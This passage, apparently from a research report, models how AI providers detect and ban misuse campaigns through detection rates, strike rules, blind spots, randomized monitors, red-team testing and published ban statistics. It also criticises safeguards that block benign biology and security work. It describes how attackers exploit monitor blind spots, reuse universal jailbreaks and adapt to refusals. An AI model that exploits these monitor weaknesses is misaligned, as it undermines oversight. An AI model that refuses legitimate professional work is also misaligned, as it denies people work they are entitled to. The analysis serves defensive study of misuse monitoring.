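The timing argument has weakened because models have since passed experts on some relevant tasks while human labour is still far from obsolete. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could consult several leading models beat a control group on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On tasks of this kind, one well-posed request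 may work as well as a long exchange between a person and a model.

OpenAI tested how much ChatGPT Agent helps novices in general, and the results bear on short campaigns. Participants without a biology background had an hour to answer 10 to 15 questions about creating a dangerous biological agent, once with ChatGPT Agent and once without. They scored 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one biological agent, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on another. The test had enough participants to detect only a large effect, and it found no such effect from an hour of use. However, the product's safeguards were active, so the result could reflect a low u as much as a high k. ChatGPT Agent is also more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

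The objection is therefore strongest for work that a model can finish on a computer. When laboratory work goes wrong, a novice still has to notice the problem, describe it and ask about it. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025, good answers alone were not enough for most people to complete such work. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

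### Agents that complete long tasks

AI agents also reduce the number of requests, because an agent can take one instruction and carry out a long series of actions, such as running programs and reading the results. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, completing a scenario takes an average of 1.7 tries instead of 3.7. Irregular tested ability in closed environments, so neither rate estimates u on a monitored service.

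Combining actions into fewer requests may not lower an attacker's overall risk of detection, because each request gives the monitor more to examine. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 actions, and each action has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests of one action each has a 37% chance of finishing the campaign. An attacker who sends ten requests of 100 actions each has the same chance, because the risk per request rises to 9.5%. If the monitor read only the instructions, and each instruction carried a 0.1% risk, the attacker who sends ten requests would have a 99% chance of finishing.

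The chance of detecting an attempt depends largely on what the monitor checks. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output at every turn. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that spent 40 hours testing the product, judged that monitoring the model's reasoning was more robust than checking only the final answer, because the monitor can take the model's intent into account. It also warned that relying heavily on this monitoring could create a single point of failure.

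No published measurement shows whether prompts or the commands they lead to matter more for detection. The closest evidence is the Mexican case, in which the hacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. A monitor that read commands would have had almost five times as many chances to notice something as one that read prompts. The campaign would have had a 34% chance of surviving if each prompt carried a 0.1% risk of a ban, but only a 0.5% chance if each command carried that risk.

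The extra evidence did not protect the agencies. Anthropic banned the hacker's accounts after investigating claims by Gambit Security, which uncovered the attack. OpenAI confirmed its own bans and thanked Gambit for its outreach in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2026). More evidence helps a defender only if the monitor recognises it and the provider acts before the agent finishes. The calculation also treats commands as independent, which is doubtful when they all follow from one instruction. A monitor that accepts a false explanation for the first command may also accept it for later ones.

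### Partial progress

The race formula counts a campaign as successful only if the attacker gets all k answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, make the same all-or-nothing assumption in nine models of cyberattacks. They divide each attack into up to 14 kinds of step, such as gaining access and stealing data, and count the attack as successful only if every step in the model succeeds. They call this a first-order approximation and explain where it does not hold.

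One problem is that success at one step can make later ones easier. An attacker who has found a way to move through a network may reuse it, so the next move is more likely to work. In the example with 20 steps, raising u from 10% to 30% for the last ten useful answers raises the chance of finishing from 15% to 28%. Success can also make later steps harder. Murray and colleagues mention an attacker who gets into a system but leaves identifying information behind, which makes it harder to avoid detection later. In a campaign against a monitored model, the equivalent would be a detection rate that rises with each suspicious request.

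A step can also partly succeed, which a pass-or-fail measure would miss. With u at 10% and d at 1%, an attacker who keeps asking gets an average of u/d, or ten, useful answers before a ban. An attacker who needed 20 could perhaps get 15 this way and find the rest elsewhere, which would raise the chance of success from 15% to 24%. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, even though no more of the AI group finished the core sequence.

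Cyberattacks often do damage before they are complete. Claims Journal describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against 30 targets and breached a few. A ban halfway through the Mexican campaign would have protected some agencies but not recovered the records already taken from others. For attacks like these, the expected number of useful answers before a ban is a better guide to the harm than the chance of completing a fixed list.

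### Unreliable answers

A wrong answer that looks right sets the attacker back more than a refusal does, because the attacker may act on it. The models in the laboratory trial often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

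Errors lower u in the race formula. If half of the apparently useful answers are wrong, u falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of getting 20 correct answers falls from 15% to 2.6%. An attacker could collect three answers to every question and compare them, but would then need 60 answers instead of 20, and the chance of getting them all before a ban would be 0.3%.

Soosahabi and Namsani propose a system that, when it detects a malicious request, returns a reply that sounds cooperative but contains nothing that works. Automated attackers use a second program, a judge, to decide which replies are successes, and the false replies are meant to fool it. In their experiments, the judges classified between 43% and 98% of the false replies as successes.

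The effect resembles that of a ban. Suppose that the monitor misses 10% of harmful answers and replaces the rest with false replies, and that the judge accepts all of the real answers and 70% of the false ones. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of producing a real success and a 63% chance of producing a false one. If the attacker can check only one apparent success, it has a 10/73 chance of being real, or about 14%, however many attempts the program makes. With blocking alone, the chance of success would approach 100% as attempts increased. An attacker who can check ten apparent successes could still reach 77%, so the defence depends on each check requiring substantial time or resources.

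Soosahabi and Namsani tested the method against three published attack programs, giving each one 50 harmful goals and two models to attack. With blocking alone, one program had confirmed successes on 20% of goals, another on 10%, and the third on 6% or 16%, depending on the model. With false replies, the first program's success rate fell to between 0% and 2%, and the other two fell to zero. The first program also stopped after about seven rounds instead of 34 or more, because it counted the false replies as successes.

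These were short searches for single answers, not campaigns of many steps. The researchers did not study how misleading replies affect innocent users who receive them by mistake, and they accept that a chatbot may sometimes need to refuse clearly. Their analysis also excludes cases where an attacker can easily verify every result. A hacker who runs a command on a live network often sees at once whether it worked, while a novice in a laboratory may need days to discover that an answer was wrong. False replies should therefore lengthen biological campaigns more than cyberattacks.

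## When one undetected attempt predicts the next

The formulas so far assume that the risk of detection on each attempt is independent of earlier attempts. On a real service, getting one request past the monitor usually makes the next more likely to pass, because attackers tend to repeat a way of asking that worked. Attackers also differ in skill, so someone who has made fifty requests undetected is probably better than average at avoiding detection and has a good chance of getting the fifty-first through.

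Tests of jailbreaks show both effects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study, tested 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations assembled by experts. It classed a variant as universal if the variant worked more than 75% of the time in at least one field, such as biological or cyber threats. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. With these variants, success on one request was a good predictor of success on the next.

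Across the ten combinations of model and field, the experts' success rates rose and fell with those of the random variants (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had improved attacks on existing weak points rather than revealing new ones. Attackers who have never met may therefore exploit the same weak point. Neither set of variants produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The study measured whether harmful answers got through, but not whether a provider would have banned the user, so it gives no value for the detection rate d.

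### What an average detection rate hides

Suppose that half of all attackers face no risk of detection and the other half face a 10% risk on each attempt. The average risk is 5%, the same as in Greenblatt's example. Over 100 attempts, however, about 50% of attackers avoid detection instead of 0.6%, and nearly all of them come from the half that faces no risk. Doubling the risk for the other half does little to offset this, because almost all of them would have been caught at 5% anyway.

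The general rule is that

mean of (1 − d)^n ≥ (1 − mean d)^n

The two sides are equal only if every attacker faces the same d or the campaign takes a single attempt. Otherwise the constant-rate formula overstates the provider's safety.

A small group of attackers is enough to cause a large error. Suppose one attacker in ten stays entirely within a blind spot, a kind of request that the monitor always misses, while the others face a detection rate of 5.6% per attempt. The average rate is still 5%. Only 0.3% of the others get through 100 attempts undetected, but everyone in the blind spot does, so about 10% of all attackers succeed, which is 17 times the constant-rate figure.

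The outcome also depends on whether attackers share the blind spot. If 20 of 200 attackers have each found one, at least 20 will succeed. If instead there is a 10% chance that all 200 find the same blind spot, and otherwise every attempt faces a 5.6% chance of detection, the chance of at least one success is 53%. That is lower than the 70% under a constant 5% chance of detection, but there is a 10% chance that all 200 succeed. Greenblatt's rule of closing the service after several cases would not help if that happened, because no cases would appear.

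### A spread of skill and a slow decline

Attackers are more likely to vary by degrees than to fall into two groups. A common way to model this is the Beta distribution, a family of curves that describe how a probability varies across a population. Under one member of the family, Beta(1,19), the average d is 5%, but 17% of attackers face a rate below 1%, and 14% face a rate above 10%. The share of attackers at each value of d is proportional to (1 − d)^18, and averaging survival over all of them gives

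survival = ∫₀¹ (1 − d)^n × 19(1 − d)^18 dd = 19/(19 + n)

For 100 attempts this is 19/119, or 16%. Beta(1,19) is an illustrative choice, since no provider has published how d varies between attackers.

| Attempts (n) | Everyone faces 5% | A tenth in a blind spot | Beta(1,19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 15% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10% | 16% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 10% | 1.9% |

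At ten attempts, the three assumptions give nearly the same answer, so it is hard to tell from short campaigns which one is right. At 100 attempts, their answers differ by a factor of up to 27.

Survival falls slowly in the Beta example because bans remove the easily detected attackers first. The average risk of detection is 1 in 20 on the first attempt, 1 in 40 among attackers who have made 20 attempts undetected, and 1 in 120 among those who have made 100, even though no individual's risk has changed. Multiplying the chances of evading detection on each attempt gives 19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 and so on, which simplifies to 19/(19 + n) after n attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 200 therefore cuts survival only from 16% to 8.7%, whereas a constant risk of 1 in 20 would cut it by a factor of about 170.

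A better monitor also reduces survival by less than the constant-rate formula predicts. If the average d doubled to 10% with a similar spread described by Beta(1,9), survival over 100 attempts would fall by about half, from 16% to 8.3%. Under a constant rate, the same improvement would cut survival more than 200-fold. The provider gains most by raising d for the attackers who are hardest to detect.

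The same mathematics appears in research on how often language models solve problems when they get many tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average failure rate falls as a power of the number of tries, instead of exponentially, only if the distribution of success rates across problems follows a power law near zero. In a campaign, the detection rate corresponds to the success rate, so survival over many attempts depends on how many attackers have a detection rate close to zero. Beta(1,19) spreads detection rates almost evenly near zero, which makes the chance of surviving n attempts roughly proportional to 1/n when n is large.

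*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that retry until one version works, found that success rates in real data do not follow a clean power law, and that a later switch to exponential behaviour could just reflect the limited size of the datasets. Real groups of attackers are also limited in size, so once only the most skilled one or two remain, survival falls exponentially again, at a rate set by their chance of detection, unless that chance is zero.

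Variation between attackers also changes the calculation for cybercrime, which assumed a constant 5% detection rate and therefore an average of 19 useful answers per account. Under Beta(1,19), the average is infinite because a few accounts go undetected almost indefinitely. Even if every account stopped at 1,000 attempts, the average would be about 75, and Greenblatt's limit of 100,000 answers would allow about 1,300 attacker accounts instead of 5,300.

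### Randomly varied monitors

Early work on randomised defences was discouraging, though varying a monitor's judgement is an obvious remedy if it misses the same requests every time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues studied image classifiers that add random noise to a picture before labelling it, a defence against pictures altered to fool them. They considered an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly until the classifier makes one mistake. They called this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

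Suppose the classifier labels altered pictures correctly 95% of the time. With fresh noise on every try, it has a 0.6% chance of being right 100 times in a row. A classifier that uses the same noise every time gives the same answer every time, so it still has a 95% chance of being right all 100 times. On a standard collection of small photographs, Lucas and colleagues found that the randomised classifier's accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries, while the fixed one's stayed level.

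Lucas and colleagues' argument assumes that attempts take little effort and carry no risk. If a single detection leads to a ban, the same inequality favours the defender, because the attacker has to evade detection every time. They did not study bans, so this is an inference from their mathematics. The table uses the 95% classifier and a monitor that detects 5% of harmful requests.

| Rule | Same judgement every time | Fresh judgement every time |
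|---|---|---|
| Retries are free | Defence holds for 100 tries: 95% | Defence holds for 100 tries: 0.6% |
| One detection leads to a ban | Attacker survives 100 attempts: 95% | Attacker survives 100 attempts: 0.6% |

The gap in the bottom row is an upper limit because a real campaign involves many different questions, which give even a fixed monitor some new chances to detect it.

Randomness helps only if it gives each attempt a new chance of being detected. Suppose a provider has ten monitors but can run only one per request. Nine never detect an attacker's phrasing, and the tenth detects it half the time. If the provider picks a monitor at random for each request, d is 5% and the attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 attempts undetected. If it permanently assigns one monitor to each account, that chance is 90%. Random selection doesn't help if none of the ten can detect the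 phrasing.

Running all ten monitors on every request would be better still, since d would be 50%. Random selection mainly saves money, which is why Greenblatt proposed it. He also suggested hiding or rewording random parts of an exchange before a monitor reads it, though this can remove the evidence the monitor needs.

A defence that switches between a few variations may work as well as a fully random one. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then removes it. Against an attack that computes harmful changes to the picture, DiffPure's accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two and 88% with fresh random noise each time. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Whether monitors of language models behave the same way is an open question.

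Randomness helps a persistent attacker when failed attempts carry no penalty. A provider might therefore use a fixed classifier to block answers, so that repeating a blocked request gains nothing, but vary the monitor that decides which accounts to investigate.

Random human review can catch attackers even in a blind spot that all the automated monitors share. Greenblatt suggested that reviewers read some requests chosen at random, or at least a few from every user. If they read 1% of requests and recognised every harmful one, attackers in the blind spot would face a d of 1%. In the example where a tenth of attackers are in a blind spot, overall survival would fall from 10.3% to 3.8%. Detecting every attacker outside the blind spot would lower it only to 10%. Random review doesn't help if the requests also look innocent to the reviewers.

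### Techniques that work on every step

How much the risk of detection compounds depends on the number of separate chances of detection, which can be much smaller than the number of requests. Suppose a campaign involves ten kinds of task with ten requests each. Each new technique carries a 20% chance of a ban when the attacker first tries it, but once it has worked, the monitor misses it every time. An attacker who needs a new technique for each kind of task has an 11% chance of finishing. An attacker who can use one technique for all ten has an 80% chance, even if the campaign takes a thousand requests.

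For this reason, safety researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing leading models' safeguards, Davies describes them as recipes that reliably produce accurate, harmful information across the many exchanges a harmful process requires. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates harmful but narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker. The jailbreak that preceded Fable 5's closure in June was even less serious. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws, which Anthropic considered routine defensive work. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of the model.

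Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale from Anthropic, scores a jailbreak technique on four factors. One is breadth, the number of distinct tasks or targets on which the technique works. The others are how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic notes that when harm depends on several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system that also grades scope.

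Anthropic's scale adds the four scores, so breadth carries the same weight whether an attack takes one step or fifty. This probably understates how much breadth matters in a long campaign. Anthropic can raise the final rating, for example when a jailbreak combines with other known ones to create a materially worse risk, and it could do so for a set of narrow techniques that together complete a campaign. But none of the four scores measures how likely the provider is to notice the technique being used. A universal jailbreak could get the attacker banned within minutes if every request triggers a flag, or keep working until the provider discovers and patches the weakness if none do.

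### Testing whole campaigns

Public test results mostly describe single attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares the safeguards of 54 models, reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A rate of 1.4% could mean that every technique works 1.4% of the time, or that 1.4% of techniques work every time. In the second case, an attacker with a working technique could succeed on every attempt.

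To estimate survival, a provider has to let red teams (people asked to attack its system) run whole campaigns against the complete defence, including human review. Greenblatt's proposed test of about 50 varied requests does this on a small scale, and he wanted several different teams to take it. A team's survival over 50 requests is an upper limit on its survival over 100, but the provider cannot assume that doubling the length squares the probability. Survival falls from 7.7% to 0.6% if the detection rate is a constant 5%, but only from 28% to 16% if the rate follows a Beta(1,19) distribution.

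Each team counts as one trial, however many requests it makes, because those requests share the team's skill and techniques. If the true survival probability is s, the chance that all m independent teams fail is (1 − s)^m. Setting this to 5% gives s ≈ 3/m. So if no team survives, the provider can say with 95% confidence that s is below about 3/m.

Ten failed campaigns are therefore consistent with a survival probability as high as about 26% (with so few trials, the approximation 3/m is slightly too high). Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 failed campaigns, and confirming Greenblatt's 0.6% takes 500. The stricter target of one survivor in 20,000 would take 60,000, which no provider could run with human experts. Red teaming alone can show that a defence is poor, but not that it would hold against 200 would-be bioterrorists.

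A provider can learn more from each campaign by recording detections without stopping the team. Suppose 20 teams make 50 requests each and the monitor detects 50 of the 1,000. If every team faced the same 5% risk, the provider would expect one or two teams to have no detections. It would expect three if a tenth of teams were in a blind spot, and between five and six under Beta(1,19). Several undetected teams alongside others with many detections would suggest that the average is misleading, and the provider could then study what the undetected teams had in common.

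The limit of 3/m applies only to attackers like the ones tested, and only if the trials are independent. Ten teams that all start from the same published jailbreaks provide less evidence than ten that work separately. Testing with teams weaker than the real attackers makes the risk look lower than it is, as the gap between random and expert variants on Grok 4.5 suggests.

Many jailbreaks can remain undiscovered even after a large number of attacks fail. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 random attack variants, so at most about 0.3% of the variants they could have drawn are universal. But their techniques can form more than 100 million variants, so about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

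## False alarms limit how readily a provider can ban

A monitor typically scores each request for how suspicious it looks and flags everything above a threshold that the provider sets. Lowering the threshold catches more of an attacker's requests, which can raise the detection rate d, but it also raises the false-positive rate f, the share of innocent requests that the monitor flags. In Greenblatt's example, the threshold that catches 5% of a competent attacker's requests also flags 0.1% of innocent ones. The same monitor could catch far more of the attacker's requests if the provider were willing to ban many innocent people.

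### Innocent users accumulate flags too

The risk of a flag compounds for innocent users just as it does for attackers. If f is 0.1% and flags are independent, someone who sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.999^1,000). A provider that banned people at the first flag would eventually lose almost all its regular customers.

The usual remedy is a strike rule, under which the provider acts only after a user gets a set number of flags. Suppose the provider acts at four flags. An innocent user who sends 1,000 requests gets one flag on average and has a 1.9% chance of reaching four. An attacker who makes 100 requests at a 5% flag rate gets five on average. The attacker has a 74% chance of reaching four flags, compared with a 99.4% chance of getting at least one.

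The table applies several strike rules to a million such innocent users and ten such attackers.

| Flags needed | Innocent users who reach it | Attackers who reach it, on average | Innocent users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632,000 | 9.9 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 264,000 | 9.6 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 8.8 | 9,100 |
| 4 | 19,000 | 7.4 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 590 | 3.8 | 150 |

Over 100 attempts, the four-flag rule protects the provider about as well as a one-flag rule with a flag rate of 1.3%. The four-flag rule does much worse against short campaigns. An attacker who makes ten requests has a 40% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.1% chance of four or more. For an attacker who makes 200 requests, the chance of four or more flags is 99%.

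Strikes also have to expire, because an innocent user who sends 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of collecting at least four flags. A provider that kept a lifetime count would end up punishing people for heavy use.

Some innocent users are flagged far more often than others. Tech Jack Solutions reported an early Anthropic figure that Claude Fable 5's classifiers switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, saw the switch in essentially every session, including one in which the only input was "hello!".

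Suppose that 1% of the million users do sensitive work and have an f of 5%, while everyone else has an f of 0.05%. The average is still about 0.1%. About 11,700 innocent users would reach four flags, 10,000 of whom do sensitive work. The monitor flags these people as often as it flags attackers, so no number of strikes can separate the two groups. A provider would have to judge a user's requests together, as history-based detection aims to do.

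### Rare attackers and the burden of review

Under the four-flag rule, reviewers would have to examine about 19,000 innocent users to find seven attackers. If they mistook 1% of the innocent users for attackers, the provider would ban 190 innocent people along with the seven attackers. For attackers to make up most of those banned, reviewers could make that mistake with no more than one innocent user in 2,600.

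Reviewers would see fewer innocent users per attacker if the provider watched a smaller group. If the same ten attackers were among 10,000 users of a separate biology service, as in Greenblatt's plan, reviewers would see about 190 innocent users for every seven attackers. Biologists would probably trigger more flags than the average user, which would offset some of this gain.

### The steps between a flag and a ban

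The detection rate is a product of four probabilities:

d = P(the monitor flags the request) × P(a reviewer looks at it) × P(the reviewer confirms it) × P(the provider acts)

Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. For example, suppose a monitor flags 95% of harmful requests, reviewers look at 20% of flags and recognise half of the harmful ones they see, and the provider bans the user in 80% of confirmed cases. Then d is 7.6%. A monitor that flagged every harmful request would raise d only to 8%, while doubling the share of flags reviewed would raise it to 15.2%.

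A classifier's test score, such as the 94.8% for OpenAI's biology monitor, is weak evidence about d, because d can never exceed the smallest of the four factors. When a provider exempts a customer from human review, as Microsoft does for some, the second factor is zero and only an automated rule can lead to a ban.

False alarms also affect the second factor, because reviewers have limited time. At an f of 0.1%, the million users in the table generate a million flags. If reviewers can just get through them all and recognise every harmful request, d is 5%. Now suppose the provider lowers the threshold so that the monitor flags 20% of harmful requests instead of 5%, but also 1% of innocent ones instead of 0.1%. Flags rise to ten million, reviewers can check only one in ten, and d falls to 2%. The attacker's chance of surviving 100 attempts rises from 0.6% to 13%. Reviewing the most suspicious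 flags first, as Greenblatt proposed, would avoid this loss.

### What providers publish about mistakes

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how often its monitors wrongly flag users for review, or what share of flags its reviewers confirm. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content, and it gives no counts of flags, bans or reversals. OpenAI does publish moderation figures for the European Union, but it counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the suspension figures are not a count of bans.

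Anthropic publishes more. The table combines the half-yearly figures it released in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

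Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have been banning people on weaker evidence, or it may have become more willing to grant appeals. The figures don't show which, partly because they combine every kind of breach.

The true number of mistaken bans is also hard to estimate. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026, but fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. If the appeal decisions were right, the true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

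For OpenAI, the evidence of false alarms is mainly individual cases. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), then apologised and restored the account eleven days later. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter wrote that the company had closed their account after they pasted in the CVs of candidates for security jobs, and had rejected their appeal with a form letter. OpenAI has not confirmed the recruiter's story.

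A user whose account is banned by mistake can lose a paid service and the work stored in it. In November 2026, many users reported that their ChatGPT accounts had been closed, and OpenAI did not announce why or how many, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026). Some had been paying $200 a month, and some lost access to their chat histories and work materials.

### A loose threshold for blocking and a strict one for banning

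Greenblatt proposed two thresholds to handle false alarms. The company might be able to afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, but it could refuse the most suspicious 2%, or pass them to a weaker model that can't help much with biological weapons. On average, an innocent user who sent 1,000 requests would get 20 refusals or weaker answers, and a reviewer would read two of the requests.

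The looser threshold lowers u, the chance that an attempt brings a useful answer, while the stricter one determines d. Suppose 5% of an attacker's requests lead to a ban after human review, and the looser threshold blocks another 45%. The attacker's chance of getting 20 useful answers falls from 36% with review alone to 15% with both, without the provider banning any more innocent people. But Greenblatt acknowledged that an attacker can learn from refusals and adjust, and he suggested looking for users who do this and banning them.

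A block tolerates more error than a ban because it costs an innocent user much less. Let p be the probability that a request or user is malicious, H the harm that acting would prevent and C the cost to an innocent user. Acting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C/(C + H)

If a cybercrime request does $1,000 of damage, which is Greenblatt's rough figure, and a mistaken block costs an innocent user $1, then blocking is worthwhile when the request has more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If a ban prevents 20 such requests but costs an innocent user $2,000 in lost work, the provider would need to be at least 9% sure that the user is an attacker. A user with four flags in the million-user example has only about a 0.04% chance of being an attacker, so a ban at that point would be unjustified without further evidence.

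For biological weapons, H could be so large that even a tiny suspicion would justify a block. The same formula could also justify banning thousands of innocent people, so a provider has reason to focus on careful review and on blocks that do little harm to innocent users before it bans more readily.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests.

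Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic does not intend to block the fourth category, benign work such as debugging and fixing known flaws, but accepts that the classifiers will block some of it.

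When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked nearly all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier.

Such a wide margin would be intolerable if each block counted as a strike. Someone who triggered a block in 5% of sessions would have a 74% chance of reaching four strikes within 100 sessions, the same as the attacker in the earlier example. Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, avoids this by specifying that a real-time block is not in itself a violation, as KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reported. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, so an attacker who triggers many blocks may still be noticed.

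Accepting more false alarms has not always added much safety. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stops their technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts programmers more often by flagging harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's own tests had shown that many weaker models could find the same flaws, so the new classifier denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

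A better classifier can reduce false alarms with less loss of protection than raising the threshold. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define dangerous biology, took advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%, and Anthropic reported that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced protection, if at all.

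### The cost to biologists and security researchers

The remaining harm falls mostly on professionals. As of August, Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so some of the people best placed to use it for medicine couldn't use it for their main work.

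Security researchers have a similar problem, because they often have to attack a system to find out whether it is safe. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Bianco argued in *The safety penalty* (2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, that restrictive models also hamper teams responding to an attack in progress.

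Providers offer exemptions to people who can prove their identity, which should help because a small group of users receives so many of the false alarms. But applying for an exemption can be burdensome. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer described asking Claude to look for simple security problems in the developer's own product. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the developer would have had to submit an identity document, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

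Approval doesn't always prevent false alarms either. Security professionals told InternetUA that even after they had been vetted, the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported losing an account despite being approved for the company's programme for security professionals.

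The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, and argued that criminals can do the same without asking for approval. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open models. If that is right, a strict provider loses honest customers while determined attackers switch to other models.

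This objection is strong for routine security work, where weaker models do about as well, but much weaker where the restricted model can do something the alternatives can't. Anthropic's assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so an attacker who moved to a laxer service would get less help. That advantage lasts only until a laxer provider offers an equally capable model. Some users also have reasons other than refusals to leave. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, said his colleagues use local systems to search for flaws partly because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want it to leave their own network.

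Even correct bans cost the provider money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Most providers would therefore have a commercial reason to demand more evidence before banning a customer than they would if safety were their only concern.

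## Evidence that builds up across requests and accounts

A strike rule counts only a user's flags. A provider can do better by also considering how many unremarkable requests came between the flags and what all the requests amount to together. Judging a user by this accumulated record is history-based detection, known in papers as stateful detection.

Past requests matter most when no single request would justify action. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the person who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A provider could not reasonably ban everyone who asks about fireworks, but the three questions together are more worrying than any one of them.

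### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide between two explanations while evidence is still arriving. A provider can use his method to decide whether a user is an attacker or innocent. After each request, the provider calculates how many times more likely the result would be from an attacker than from an innocent user, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the user's running score. The provider acts once the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the tolerated error, the highest acceptable chance of ever acting against an innocent user.

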